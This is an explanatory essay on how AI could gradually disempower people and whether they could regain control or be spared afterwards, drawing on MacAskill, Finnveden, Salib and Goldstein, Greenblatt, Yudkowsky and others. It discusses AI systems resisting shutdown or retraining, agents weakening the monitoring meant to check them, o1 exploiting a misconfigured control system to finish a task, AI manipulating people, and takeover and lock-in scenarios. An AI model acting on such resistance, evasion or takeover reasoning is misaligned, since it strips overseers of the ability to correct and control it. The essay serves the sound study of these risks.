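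But the rest of the economy could not grow by 30% a year forever. Once it ran out of room to expand, a smaller human economy could in principle catch up, unless machines already held everything it needed to grow. Whether people lose influence permanently therefore depends on who gets the resources that nobody owns yet, nearly all of which are in space.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill suggests that star systems may be much easier to defend than to conquer. If so, whoever reached them first, or was richest when they were auctioned, could keep them indefinitely. He estimates that sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, would probably take only minutes or hours of the sun's total output. An hour of that output equals about two billion years of current world energy use, so the launches would require an enormous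 industry in space.

A head start in space might not guarantee a lasting lead. If the first spacecraft travelled at 99% of the speed of light and a rival's left ten years later at 99.9%, the second would overtake the first about 1,100 light years from Earth. The Milky Way is roughly 100,000 light years across, so the latecomer could still claim most of it. To prevent that, the leader would have to travel at very close to the maximum possible speed or stop others from launching. In a Forethought interview, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss how SpaceX's Starship rocket could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity, whether it could use this lead to keep rivals out of space, and how the rivals might fight back.

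Machines could fill the galaxy without shutting people out, as long as someone on Earth could still change what the machines did. In MacAskill's description, the spacecraft build radio telescopes to receive further instructions, so people could regain a great deal of influence by retaking control of the transmitters.

### How AI could preserve a goal for millions of years

People might also fail to regain influence because whatever replaced them was extremely stable. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would allow somebody to build institutions that pursued a chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. AGI here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human.

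The first step is to record the goal in detail. A written constitution leaves many questions open, and the people who wrote it eventually die. An AGI trained to understand the constitution could answer questions about cases they never imagined, and officials could start a new copy whenever they had a dispute. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

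The copies also have to stay accurate. Suppose each copy of a piece of data has an independent 1% chance of damage before the next check, and the system keeps whatever most copies agree on. The chance of an error is 1% with one copy, about 0.03% with three, and less than one in two billion with eleven. The copies must also be far apart, so that one earthquake or meteor can't destroy them all. Ord puts the existential risk from natural disasters at about 1 in 10,000 this century. If that rate held, humanity would have a 37% chance of surviving such disasters for a million years. Finnveden and colleagues expect an AI civilisation to have a better chance, because machines don't catch diseases and could use nuclear power if dust blocked the sun.

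An AI system's goals can change as it learns, even if it was copied accurately, so the institution could regularly reset its systems to the original version. When a hard case came up, it could start several fresh copies, give each one the relevant information in a different order, and see whether they agreed. If some argument kept changing the systems' goals, the institution could prevent them from encountering it. In the extreme case, it could ban philosophy and new technology.

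If rulers didn't age, another source of change would be lost. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that the death of leaders was by far the biggest cause of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But they also cite the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer without ageing. Presumably most dictators lose power in other ways first, so not ageing would add little to a ruler's time in power unless the ruler could prevent those too.

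MacAskill thinks rulers could also choose the values of the next generation, whether AI or human, so that it approves of the existing order. Such a society might never change, even though it could, because nobody with power would want it to.

### What the lock-in argument assumes

Finnveden and colleagues claim this kind of stability is feasible but say little about how likely it is. Leaving aside encounters with aliens, they think a society could, more likely than not, remain stable for a trillion years, though they are less sure about preventing changes in AI systems' goals than about copying data. The writer Holden Karnofsky finds lock-in plausible, but in *Weak point in “most important century”* he calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

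Above all, the argument assumes a dominant institution that has uncontested military and economic power and wants to keep it. Such an institution could rely on slow, inefficient AI systems that it understood thoroughly, because it could forbid everyone else to use better ones. According to *What is lock in*, the definition Riedel uses also requires a single agency that makes decisions at the highest level and has values that don't change.

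Gradual disempowerment begins without any such institution. Many companies and states compete, and nobody has chosen a goal for them all to preserve. The lock-in argument therefore shows only that gradual disempowerment could become permanent if a dominant power emerged from it.

That power could become permanent even if it was insecure at first. MacAskill imagines a world government that can probably hold on for ten years, uses that time to secure another 20, then uses those to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the government has a 10% chance of falling in the first period, and that chance halves in each later period, its chance of lasting for ever is about 81%.

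People could use the same methods to protect themselves. A stable institution could enforce a permanent right to land or an income, which would keep these legal protections from slowly eroding. It could also be set up so that only a democratic vote could change it. Finnveden and colleagues think some stability may even be necessary to stop anyone from locking in bad values later. But people would have to set up such an institution while they still had the influence to do so.

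### Whether people could respond later

Davidson thinks people can leave most of the work on gradual disempowerment until later. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he contrasts it with an AI takeover or a coup, where people might not see the danger until it was too late, and where powerful opponents would resist any attempt to stop them. People could watch gradual disempowerment as it happened, understand it much better than anyone does today, and use powerful AI to help them respond. If it threatened to disempower everyone completely, everyone would have a very strong reason to fix it.

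Waiting improves some responses. Governments will know more about how to tax automated companies once they have seen how those companies make money. But other responses depend on influence that people have now and could lose while they wait. For example, governments could probably agree on rules for claiming star systems more easily before anyone can reach them, because nobody yet knows who would get there first. A power company can keep enough trained engineers to run its grid by hand much more cheaply than it can train new ones after the last has retired. In the growth example, people who spent ten years studying the problem would understand it better but find it ten times as hard to solve.

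MacAskill also warns that the point of no return could come well before the technology for permanent control exists, because a group that was secure for long enough could then develop it. Davidson's plan also needs AI systems that give honest help, but in his own best version of the scenario, most people gradually stop wanting such systems.

Jedlička argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that backlash and uneven adoption could make the loss of human influence take different paths or reverse. But a country that kept people in charge would offer a way back only as long as it could compete with other countries.

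### Orders that looked permanent

No government in history has lasted even 5,000 years, and Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12. Finnveden and colleagues argue that a future government could last much longer, because the main causes of past upheavals could disappear. They name foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technologies that favour new values, and rebellion. Japan, for instance, had almost completely suppressed guns until an American fleet arrived in 1853 and gave its government a reason to rearm. A world government would face no foreign fleets. It would also face no disruptive inventions once technological progress had ended, and it would not depend on human supporters who might change sides.

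MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves unpredictably for a while but always settles into a slot. Finnveden and colleagues similarly argue that if a society has some fixed chance each year of entering a very stable state, it will eventually enter one. This reasoning doesn't show which state that would be, and it could be one in which people kept their influence.

Finnveden and colleagues don't claim that their list of causes is complete, and a very stable order could have weaknesses that no earlier order had. They are most uncertain about computer security, since a single attack might do worldwide damage if power were highly centralised. Storing many copies would not help against a flaw that all the copies shared. Past collapses are weak evidence that an AI-run order would fall within a few centuries, because it might lack the weaknesses that brought down earlier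 ones, but they are a better reason not to be confident that it would last for a million years.

### Whether competition would reopen a way back

If no institution ever became dominant, rival AI systems might keep overturning one another's plans, and no set of values would prevail for long. Robin Hanson agreed with most of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* but, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, disputed its treatment of lock-in. Finnveden and colleagues cite him for a different picture of space colonisation, in which colonies vary widely and selection favours some over others.

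Even if power passed to a ruler with different values every decade, people would remain powerless as long as none of those rulers wanted to share power with them. If each new ruler instead had an independent 1% chance of restoring people's influence, there would be a 63% chance that at least one would do so within 1,000 years. Frequent changes of ruler would then make permanent exclusion unlikely, although the next ruler might take the influence away again. Each ruler's chance of restoring it could also be far below 1% if rulers who shared power with people tended to lose to those who didn't.

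Rivals sometimes recruit powerless people as allies. In 1775 Lord Dunmore, the British governor of Virginia, offered freedom to people enslaved by American rebels if they would fight for the king, and hundreds joined him within weeks. But Dunmore needed soldiers. People who could neither fight nor work as well as a machine would have much less to offer, unless they still held something a rival wanted, such as legal title to land or a vote that made the rival's rule legitimate.

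Competition might also end in a permanent stalemate. Finnveden and colleagues give an example of lock-in in which many independent groups send out waves of colonists until global coordination becomes permanently impossible. No group imposes its values on the rest, but nobody can ever again change the direction of civilisation as a whole. If territory were also easy to defend, each group could keep whatever it held when the stalemate began, however weak it was. People who still held a few star systems could therefore keep them, but those who owned nothing by then might never get anything.

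## Whether trying to regain control would provoke suppression

Neglect, rising rents and low birth rates could ruin people without anyone attacking them, but violence might follow if people who had lost their influence tried to regain it. A small group of rulers, or AI systems that no human directed, might hold power by then. They might have tolerated people for decades as harmless dependants, but the attempt to regain control would give them a reason to treat people as a threat.

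An attempt to regain control could be as ordinary as switching off or retraining an AI system. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein count both as attacks on the system, because either would stop it from pursuing its goals. A company would regard replacing a faulty model as maintenance, but a capable model with its own goals would have much the same reason to resist as it would in an armed attack. In October 2026, OpenAI described agents that had weakened the monitoring meant to keep them in check, though it could not say whether they were avoiding control or just continuing with a task.

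### When a revolt would be worth the risk

Whether people would revolt depends on their chance of success, *p*, the gain if they succeed, *G*, the punishment if they fail, *S*, and the effort of trying, *E*. A revolt is worth attempting if *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*S* + *E*. With a gain of 100, a punishment of 50 and an effort of 5, people revolt only if their chance of success is above about 37%.

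| Situation | Gain | Punishment | Effort | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 50 | 5 | 37% |
| Life is already comfortable | 20 | 50 | 5 | 79% |
| Punishment is ten times as harsh | 100 | 500 | 5 | 84% |
| People will die if they do nothing | 100 | 0 | 5 | 5% |

Below the threshold there is peace, and the government has no need for mass arrests. The peace looks the same whether people's chance of success is 36% or 1%, and whether the government would answer a revolt with negotiations or a massacre. The absence of repression therefore doesn't show that people are safe, since it may only mean that nobody has tried to regain control.

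AI would probably make attempts to regain control less likely to succeed by replacing soldiers and police, who, as Kulveit and colleagues note, can refuse orders. Soldiers may refuse because they have friends or relatives among the protesters, which robots would not. In Petrograd in 1917, soldiers ordered to put down protests joined the protesters instead, and the tsar abdicated within days.

The model also treats people as one person, which makes revolt look easier than it is. Each rebel faces the punishment alone, but everybody shares the gain, so most people would rather let somebody else go first.

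### Why the losing side might act early

If people's chance of success is falling, they may do better to act before it drops below the threshold. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational governments fight when war destroys some of what they are fighting over and a deal could spare both sides the damage. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer a deal to a war, but at least one would later have a reason to break it.

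Suppose two sides are dividing income worth 100, of which 10 arrives before the balance of power shifts and 90 afterwards. A war costs each side 10. The declining side would have a 60% chance of winning a war now, so fighting is worth 50 to it (60% of 100, minus 10). If it waits until its chance has dropped to 20%, a war will be worth only 8 (20% of 90, minus 10), and the rising side will have no reason to offer it more than that. Even if it gets all of the first 10, waiting is worth at most 18, so it fights. Both sides would do better if the declining side got 55 of the 100 and the rising side got 45, but the rising side can't credibly promise to keep to that split after it becomes strong enough to give less.

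Fearon stresses that a declining side can fight without expecting an attack, because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. This fits people losing influence to AI rather well, since they might never face an invasion and still have to accept whatever terms were available to them in the machine economy.

The result depends on how sudden the decline is. If the declining side's chance of winning drops only from 60% to 58%, waiting is worth about 52, which is better than fighting. Many small drops could take that side from 60% to 20% without war ever looking better than waiting another year. Gradual disempowerment is therefore less likely than a sudden loss of power to start a war, but people could lose nearly everything without ever having a good time to fight.

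The rising side usually has even less reason to start a fight. Monteiro and Debs (2018) note in *An Economic Theory of War* that the standard models predict rising states will keep the peace so that their power keeps growing, although Germany and Japan did not do so in the Second World War. Powerful AI systems with hostile goals might likewise behave well during the decades when they were taking over people's work, so their good behaviour would be weak evidence of how they would respond to a later challenge.

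Some concessions also make the next demand harder to resist. In 1939 the Soviet Union asked Finland for some tiny islands near Leningrad. According to Fearon, the Finns refused partly because they feared Stalin would use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that both had wanted to avoid. Powell (2006) shows that such disputes work much like wars to stop a rising rival. Similarly, if people gave up their last manual control over the power grid, they would lose part of their ability to refuse the next demand.

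A rising power can reassure its rivals by limiting its own strength or letting them gain too, as European states sometimes did when one of them acquired territory. AI-run companies might, for instance, leave chip factories under human control. This would help only until the companies could build their own.

People can act early without violence. While they still hold office and run the power stations, they can change the law or refuse to automate the army. But a government might use force against other humans before using any against machines. *Will Competition Over Advanced AI Lead to War* argues that the commitment problem adds to the risk of a pre-emptive war as one state approaches superintelligence.

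Fights can also start by mistake. Each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has reasons to hide or exaggerate that strength. Before their war in 1904, Japan couldn't convince Russia of its strength by explaining how it planned to win, because that would have made winning harder. People planning to retake control would also struggle to prove their strength without revealing their plans. They might also revolt believing they had an even chance of winning when the real chance was 10%.

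### What happened to kings who used their powers

In the exchange about British kings under *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit argued that the kings' power had faded while its forms remained, and his critic argued that they had lost it through bloodshed or the threat of it. The two accounts are more compatible than the argument suggests. James I claimed the right to rule by his own will, but according to *The English Civil War and the Glorious Revolution*, a textbook chapter, he avoided demands that would have provoked serious resistance, and members of Parliament grumbled without rebelling. His son Charles I tried to use the powers his father had claimed, raising money without Parliament's consent. Civil war broke out in 1642 and led to his execution. Brewminate's *King Charles I* describes a political culture that prized harmony and saw open conflict as a failure, so the years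 of calm beforehand gave little warning.

No British monarch has refused consent to an act of Parliament since Queen Anne in 1708. This is compatible with both Kulveit's reading, that the power has withered and nobody thinks of using it, and the critic's, that later monarchs saw what had happened to Charles I and complied to keep their privileges.

The readings imply different dangers for people who still nominally run an automated state. Suppose a president gives an order that conflicts with the goals of the state's AI systems. If Kulveit is right, the order will have no effect. If the critic is right, giving it will put the president in danger. The first danger would be a reason to test human control regularly while failures are still harmless, and the second would be a reason to run those tests early, before the systems are strong enough to retaliate.

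Another participant in the discussion adds that medieval kings were never as powerful as they claimed. Lords kept them because a royal court could settle disputes without much bloodshed, and removed kings who became too unpopular. Once kings tried to take real power, lords no longer had that reason to keep them. People might similarly keep some authority if AI systems with conflicting goals found a human court useful as a neutral judge, though only while its rulings suited the most powerful systems.

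The people who defeated the kings needed farms, clean water and a tolerable climate as much as the royal family did, so they had no reason to threaten these things after the fighting. AI systems that defeated people might not need these things.

### Whether resistance would lead to all or nothing

The writer John Clark Levin thinks resistance would lead to either few deaths or the deaths of nearly everyone. He disputes the idea that AI systems might kill billions as a side effect of industrial expansion and leave the rest alone, a possibility that Greenblatt's estimates allow for. Levin argues that people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight desperately, and would either defeat the AI before it had a decisive advantage or give it a reason to exterminate them.

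Levin adds that societies tend to withstand an attack until their defences fail, and then suffer enormous losses. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until they run out of beds, and an army can protect civilians from massacre until it loses. He also compares the possible outcomes to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. Of those that do kill someone, about half kill everyone on board.

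Levin gives a 29% chance to extinction or the survival of a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions. He gives an 8% chance to superintelligence killing between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance to it killing fewer than 1%. He expects about 89% of people to die in a takeover, compared with about half in Greenblatt's estimate. Levin's figure seems to count futures as takeovers only if more than 1% of people die. If about half of people die in the 8% group, the average for those futures is (29 + 4)/37, or 89%. That average would leave out takeovers that killed almost nobody, making takeovers look deadlier than Levin's own probabilities imply.

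The revolt model supports Levin's first step. People who will die anyway have nothing to lose from punishment, so they might fight even if their chance of success were as low as 5%. But Levin also says that large-scale passive deaths would require people to lose all their power almost instantly, and gradual disempowerment could also cause such deaths. People could lose control of the army and the factories, and the habit of acting together, long before the climate became dangerous. They might then have no chance of success by the time they were desperate enough to fight.

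The second step of his argument is weaker. Resistance gives an AI a reason to stop the rebels, but killing everyone is only one way to do that. A system that could exterminate humanity could probably also confiscate its weapons and computers. Disasters can also kill a large share of people without killing nearly everyone. The Black Death killed somewhere between a third and a half of Europe's population.

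Levin would reply that an AI may not choose the option that harms it least. In his view, present-day systems that defy people have usually slipped into a deluded or malicious persona, so a future system might kill people even if doing so greatly harmed its own interests. If so, estimates based on what a rational AI would gain from violence are too optimistic, but people also have less reason to think that staying passive would keep them safe.

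### Whether legal rights for AI systems could keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein look for a way to make peace worthwhile for both humans and misaligned AI systems. They start with a simple game in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone.

| | AI systems attack | AI systems leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI systems 0 |
| **Humans leave AI systems alone** | Humans 0, AI systems 5,000 | 3,000 each |

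Peace is much better for both humans and AI systems than mutual attack, but each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. A contract not to attack wouldn't help, because if the AI systems broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it.

Giving AI systems a right not to be deleted might not help either. Humans would give something up by granting it and would be tempted to withdraw it later. Small changes to the model's payoffs can also make the right useless. For example, no version of it produces peace in the model if a successful surprise attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000.

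Salib and Goldstein therefore propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies already can. An AI system could then invent a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could enforce the bargain. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth more to a side than the 5,000 it would gain from a successful attack. There is some evidence that trade makes people favor peace. In one experiment, Israelis given Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace.

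The calculation assumes trade will last long enough. If there is a 0.1% chance after each trade that no more will follow, the expected total is only 3,000, and attacking is still better. Mutual attack also remains a stable outcome in Salib and Goldstein's model, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. They hope a public grant of rights would help both sides expect peace.

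Fearon describes two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings can't make them safe, because the victim would never get a chance to retaliate. The proposal for AI rights works only if each side gains more from trading with the other than from killing it. Salib and Goldstein accept that it would fail if human work lost its value to AI systems, or if the systems could win a war with trivial losses. Gradual disempowerment would tend to cause the first and might well cause the second. AI rights could make the early years safer, while people still had work to sell, but would do much less to protect people who tried to regain control after decades of dependence.

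Another of their suggestions, which depends less on human work, is that humans could threaten to destroy something AI systems need more than people do, such as the factories that make advanced chips. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and the AI systems had a 99% chance of winning the rest. Their expected share from war would be about 79%, so they would do better to accept any peace that left humans with less than about 21%. However, humans would need to be able to carry out the threat even after a surprise attack, and AI systems would have a strong reason to quietly remove that ability first.

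### Responses short of force

Even a ruler who faced a real challenge might not use force. Suppose a revolt has a 5% chance of succeeding, and the ruler would lose 1,000 if it did. By ignoring the revolt, the ruler would lose 50 on average. If the ruler would lose 20 by crushing it and 10 by buying people off, the ruler will buy them off. If the revolt has only a 0.1% chance, the ruler would lose 1 on average by ignoring it, which is less than with either response. Suppression is most likely when people are strong enough to worry a ruler but too weak to win, and when the ruler would lose more by responding in other ways.

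Rulers can also combine concessions with force. Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, banned socialist organisations in 1878 and introduced health insurance for workers in 1883, partly to draw them away from socialism. The socialists still won more votes than any other party in 1890. Bismarck's Germany couldn't take repression very far because it needed its workers. An automated state wouldn't have that limit, but it could also afford far more generous concessions.

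Persuasion might make suppression unnecessary. A commenter on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* notes that French aristocrats read Voltaire even though he attacked their privileges, because few writers on their own side were as witty. AI systems could similarly talk people out of wanting control back. The commenter is fairly hopeful, though, because AI would also make witty writing easy to produce. Even if people who favoured human control paid for only 1% of what AI systems wrote, that 1% might be as entertaining as the rest, and readers could choose the message they preferred, assuming they still decided what they read.

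A ruler who felt secure could ignore people rather than suppress them. Before he became king, Charles III spent years writing to ministers about farming, architecture and much else, and nobody saw a need to stop him. People could likewise go on voting, protesting and passing resolutions safely but without any effect.

Being ignored would keep people safe only while they had no realistic way to become dangerous again. Even a ruler with nothing to fear from crowds could worry that a few engineers with enough computing power might build a rival AI system. The simplest precaution would be to take away advanced chips and watch anyone who knew how to make them. That would take much less effort than killing everyone and would leave most daily life unchanged, but it would remove one of the last ways for people to regain control.

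## Whether disempowered humans would live on in comfort

A ruler who took away people's advanced chips could still leave them with good homes, food and medicine. Some writers who expect people to lose nearly all their influence think they would then live better than they do now. Their argument has three premises:

1. Keeping everyone alive and well would take almost none of a vast AI civilisation's resources.
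2. At least some powerful AI systems will care about people, if only slightly.
3. Nothing will prevent those systems from acting on that care.

If all three are true, people could live well without any power, and several of the routes to extinction could be avoided. An AI system that cared about people and had resources to spare could feed those whom companies neglected, pay the rent of those whom machines outbid, and shelter everyone from a ruined climate.

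### How little people would cost

The Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. If machines built a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors around the whole Sun, they could leave a gap that kept the Earth in daylight and lose only that share of their energy. Supporting people without natural sunlight would take even less. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people use about 800 gigawatts, or two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output. Cooled shelters with food grown under lamps might take 11 kilowatts per person, or about two parts in ten trillion of the Sun's output for all eight billion.

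If machines kept humans alive, they would probably lose more from the delay than from the energy used. Distant galaxies move out of reach as the universe expands, so a civilisation that starts spreading later can reach fewer of them. In a comment on Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guesses that keeping the Earth livable would delay expansion by closer to a month than a year, and that an AI would gain only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing people. Vladimir Nesov, in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, puts the number of reachable galaxies at about 4 billion, so the gain would be equivalent to somewhere between 0.4% of one galaxy and four galaxies.

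### Why slight care might be enough

A trillionth of the world's present output is about $100 a year, and Christiano thinks most societies would willingly spend more than that on many aims, including helping aliens and treating fictional characters well. He expects AI systems to have similarly messy preferences because they learn by imitating people, who are somewhat kind, and because developers reward them for behaving kindly. Training also does little to remove a preference so weak that it hardly affects performance.

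Nesov thinks training on human writing might leave AI systems with about as much regard for people as people would have for a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Few people would let the octopuses die out if saving them were safe and took almost no resources. He also rejects the comparison with factory-farmed animals, which suffer because farmers make money from their bodies. Superintelligent AI systems, he argues, would have no use for people and so no reason to keep them in conditions that made them suffer. This argument is less reassuring about the decades when people are losing influence but still have money and votes, because AI systems could manipulate them to get both.

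Beren Millidge, who doubts that owning capital would keep people in power, is more hopeful about how they would live afterwards. In a November 2025 essay, he compares them to the descendants of aristocrats, who have lost their families' power but enjoy electricity and modern medicine. Poor people in rich countries also live far better than poor people did in the eighteenth century, because a much richer society pays for their health care and housing, not because they live on returns from eighteenth-century investments. Millidge expects power to be spread among many AI systems with different goals, some of which might support people out of charity, curiosity or respect for their creators. He suggests that a single planet-sized computer could run simulated worlds for billions of humans as a hobby.

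Beren also points to rich countries' spending on welfare and foreign aid, since even the aid is a share of their output about a million times larger than a billionth. He estimates that a billionth of all galaxies would give people hundreds of galaxies, but he counts every galaxy in the observable universe, and most of those are already out of reach. By Nesov's count, people would get about four galaxies, which is still around 50 stars for everyone now alive.

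Welfare is weak evidence of charity, because its recipients can vote and many of the people who pay for it expect to need it one day. The eighteenth-century comparison has a similar flaw, since employers and armies needed the poor throughout the period when poor people's lives improved. Foreign aid is a better comparison because its recipients have no vote in the countries that pay. Rich societies do give something to these powerless strangers, but the aid has not made them comfortable. About 800 million people live on less than $3 a day. Nobody has provided an extra dollar a day for each of them, though it would cost about $300 billion a year, or 0.3% of the world's output.

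### Why a low price doesn't guarantee a buyer

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) that the size of the solar system would not be enough to make superintelligent AI systems leave the Earth alone. He compares the share of sunlight that falls on the Earth to $77 of the roughly $170 billion held by Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire. Arnault won't send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it; he would also have to want to. Even if he spent his money at random, $77 at a time, he would run out after fewer than three billion purchases, so the chance that he would pay for any particular thing would be tiny.

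Yudkowsky also doesn't expect AI systems to stop at a modest amount of energy, because developers train them on harder and harder problems, and persistence helps to solve hard problems. In 2024 OpenAI tested its o1 model on a task that required breaking into another program. When a fault in the test kept that program from starting, the model found a misconfigured control system, used it to start a new copy of the program, and had the copy print out the answer. Yudkowsky argues that if one company did build an easygoing AI, that company or a competitor would soon build a more determined one that made more money.

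Several readers objected to the example of Arnault. He has given roughly $100 million to charity, more than a million times the $77, so anyone who expected him to spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. Yudkowsky's defenders replied that Arnault chooses the causes he gives to, such as the repair of Notre-Dame. Another reader pointed out that people would need only one planet and would be asking to keep the one they already had, which is a more sympathetic request than asking for cash. One response imagines a superintelligence whose many earlier versions could each demand a planet too, and which thinks those versions deserve planets more than humans do.

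Yudkowsky is right that the size of the universe can't save people unless something in it wants them saved, and he accepts that an AI that did want this could easily do it. But it still matters that saving them would take few resources, because more AI systems could then help, and they wouldn't have to care as much to do it. A billionth of today's world output is about $100,000 a year. If that were the whole cost of ending extreme poverty, thousands of people could each pay it alone, and somebody almost certainly would.

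A commenter on Greenblatt's notes objects that even a billionth of the reachable universe is several galaxies, and that an AI that mildly preferred a universe with people in it might still choose an extra galaxy every time. Similarly, someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. Greenblatt replies that he means a different kind of care, in which an AI is willing to give up a small fixed share of whatever it has. He thinks humans often behave like this, and that even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to get another galaxy.

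The argument for comfort depends on what kind of care AI systems have, as well as how much. A weak rule against killing people to take their things could protect them however large the universe is, but a weak liking for people could be outweighed by a big enough alternative.

### How likely AI systems are to care

In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt guesses that there is about an 85% chance that AI systems that had taken over would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive, and about a 20% chance that a small motivation would not be enough. Together these give about a 70% chance that the systems would have such a motivation and that it would be enough. It might fail because the systems were too impatient to accept even a month's delay, for instance, or because they never acted on it. Human organisations are bad at pursuing very small priorities unrelated to their main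 work, and Greenblatt thinks it possible, though unlikely, that AI systems would have the same failing.

More than half of Greenblatt's confidence that AI systems would keep people alive comes from the possibility that someone else would reward the systems for it, rather than from kindness. The reward might come from aliens they met later who cared about other species. One reader who accepts most of Greenblatt's reasoning puts the chance that AI systems would care even slightly about people at 10–15% at most. This reader gives only about a 1% chance to such care coming from preferences left over from training, because he thinks developers who could instil real concern for people would probably have prevented the takeover as well.

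Soares similarly argues that making a superintelligent AI care a tiny bit about people would be almost as hard as aligning it completely. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book, he and Yudkowsky warn against treating alignment as a single scale, because a system that behaves nicely 95% of the time today isn't necessarily 95% nice. Its reasons for behaving well now may lead to nothing good for people later. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they accept that people might survive, but call this a niche scenario and say extinction is overwhelmingly more likely.

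Neither side has much data, because humans are the only example of a highly intelligent species, and Christiano and Soares disagree about how much a single example shows. As a rough comparison, Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, estimated what share of species die out when a much more capable one appears, using cases such as large animals after humans arrived and island birds after people introduced other mammals. The estimates range from zero to 67%, with a weighted average of about 7%.

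That average is reassuring only if people would resemble a typical species. Most species survived because humans had no use for their habitat or never noticed them. Humans need a lot of land and energy and would live beside the machines, so they would be more like the large animals, which did much worse. Horses, which Soares discusses, survived in smaller numbers after they stopped being useful. The United States had more than 20 million around 1915 but only about 3 million by 1960, after cars and tractors had replaced them. People kept the remaining horses largely because they enjoyed having them, and many of those horses lived very well. If the machines cared slightly about humans, they might likewise keep a small population in comfort but leave no place for most people.

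### What AI systems might want for people

An AI could care about people without giving them the lives they wanted. In 2013 Jeff Bezos paid to raise Apollo rocket engines from the sea floor. A commenter on Nesov's post cites this as evidence that the very rich do preserve things they have no use for, but adds that the owner decides how to preserve them. An AI that preserved humans might decide that a stored brain scan was good enough.

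Soares argues that there are many ways to care about the wishes of weaker beings, and that most of them would go badly for people. An AI might grant every wish literally, and then perhaps only the most careful wishers would survive. It would also have to decide whether to satisfy a baby's present desires or let the baby grow up. Soares doubts that even humans care about weaker beings in the way people would need an AI to care about them. If he could satisfy every fish in the sea for $5, he would rather spend the money on helping the fish become creatures who understand friendship.

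A commenter called habryka expects ordinary ideas of kindness to break down when a very powerful system pursues one precise version of them as far as it can. A reply to him argued that some options are good under most versions of kindness. People may disagree about what makes a fish's life go well, for example, but nearly all would choose clean water over poison. A cautious AI could look for ways to treat humans that are good under almost any idea of human welfare, which would probably include providing enough food, safety and freedom. This works if the AI is unsure what kindness requires, but fails if it has a definite and strange idea of human welfare, such as keeping everyone in constant pleasure.

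If AI systems can pick up a trace of kindness from human writing, they could also pick up a trace of the enjoyment some people take in having power over others. Christiano thinks this is less likely, because developers reward AI systems for kindness and seldom have reason to reward spite. Even so, a slightly cruel system could do a lot of harm if nobody could remove it. Some people therefore think survival at the mercy of a misaligned AI could be worse than extinction.

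Ways of keeping humans alive that use fewer resources would also leave more people unhappy. Greenblatt thinks that keeping people only as minds uploaded to computers might take about a trillionth of available resources, much less than preserving the Earth. An AI that cared very little about humans might do only this. Some people would welcome uploading as a way to live much longer, but others would regard it as death. Greenblatt also counts it as death if the person would object even after thinking it over.

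Nesov is more optimistic about people's quality of life. He argues that a superintelligence could use whatever resources it set aside for people about as well as possible, and that it would leave people real challenges if they needed them. The limit would be the amount of matter and energy they received. This is plausible if the AI wants people to flourish by their own standards, but if its aim were mistaken, its skill would make the results worse.

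### Whether competition would squeeze out charity

Beren's main worry is that AI systems might compete so hard that none could support people without losing out to rivals. How serious this is depends on how much support people would need. Suppose industry doubles every year, and one AI gives a fixed share of its growth to people while its rivals give nothing. If it gives 1%, its size relative to its rivals halves after 100 years. This takes 1,000 years if it gives 0.1%, and a billion years if it gives a billionth. Industry would run out of room to grow long before a billion years had passed, so slower growth alone would never eliminate support that small.

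War would give AI systems a stronger reason to abandon charity toward humans than the prospect of slower growth would. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AI systems is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Expanding a few days sooner would bring the AI systems as a group almost no benefit, but in a war those few days could decide which system got most of the resources. Even a system that liked people might then take their land or let them die in order to win.

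Beren gives several reasons to expect less ruthless competition. AI systems may be able to communicate and cooperate much better than people do, and they would have reason to avoid a race that destroyed what they valued. Like MacAskill, he expects star systems to be easy to defend, so an AI that controlled one could use some of its energy to support people without fearing attack by a neighbour. But this would not protect people while all the AI systems were still on Earth, and people living around one star would have nowhere else to go if the AI that controlled it lost interest in them.

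Beren fears a single dominant AI more than a large number of them, but it is hard to say which would be safer for people. If each system had an independent 20% chance of caring about people, there would be an 89% chance that at least one of ten cared. But AI companies use similar data and methods, and many systems may be copies of one model. If all ten shared the same values, the chance would be little higher than 20%. With more systems, there are also more potential rivals to fight.

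Nesov, by contrast, emphasises coordination. If AI systems can agree to prevent their values from drifting, even minimal care for people could last indefinitely. A dominant coalition that cared slightly about people might therefore be the safest arrangement, because it could support them without falling behind any competitor. But a dominant coalition would be the most dangerous arrangement if its members didn't care about people at all.

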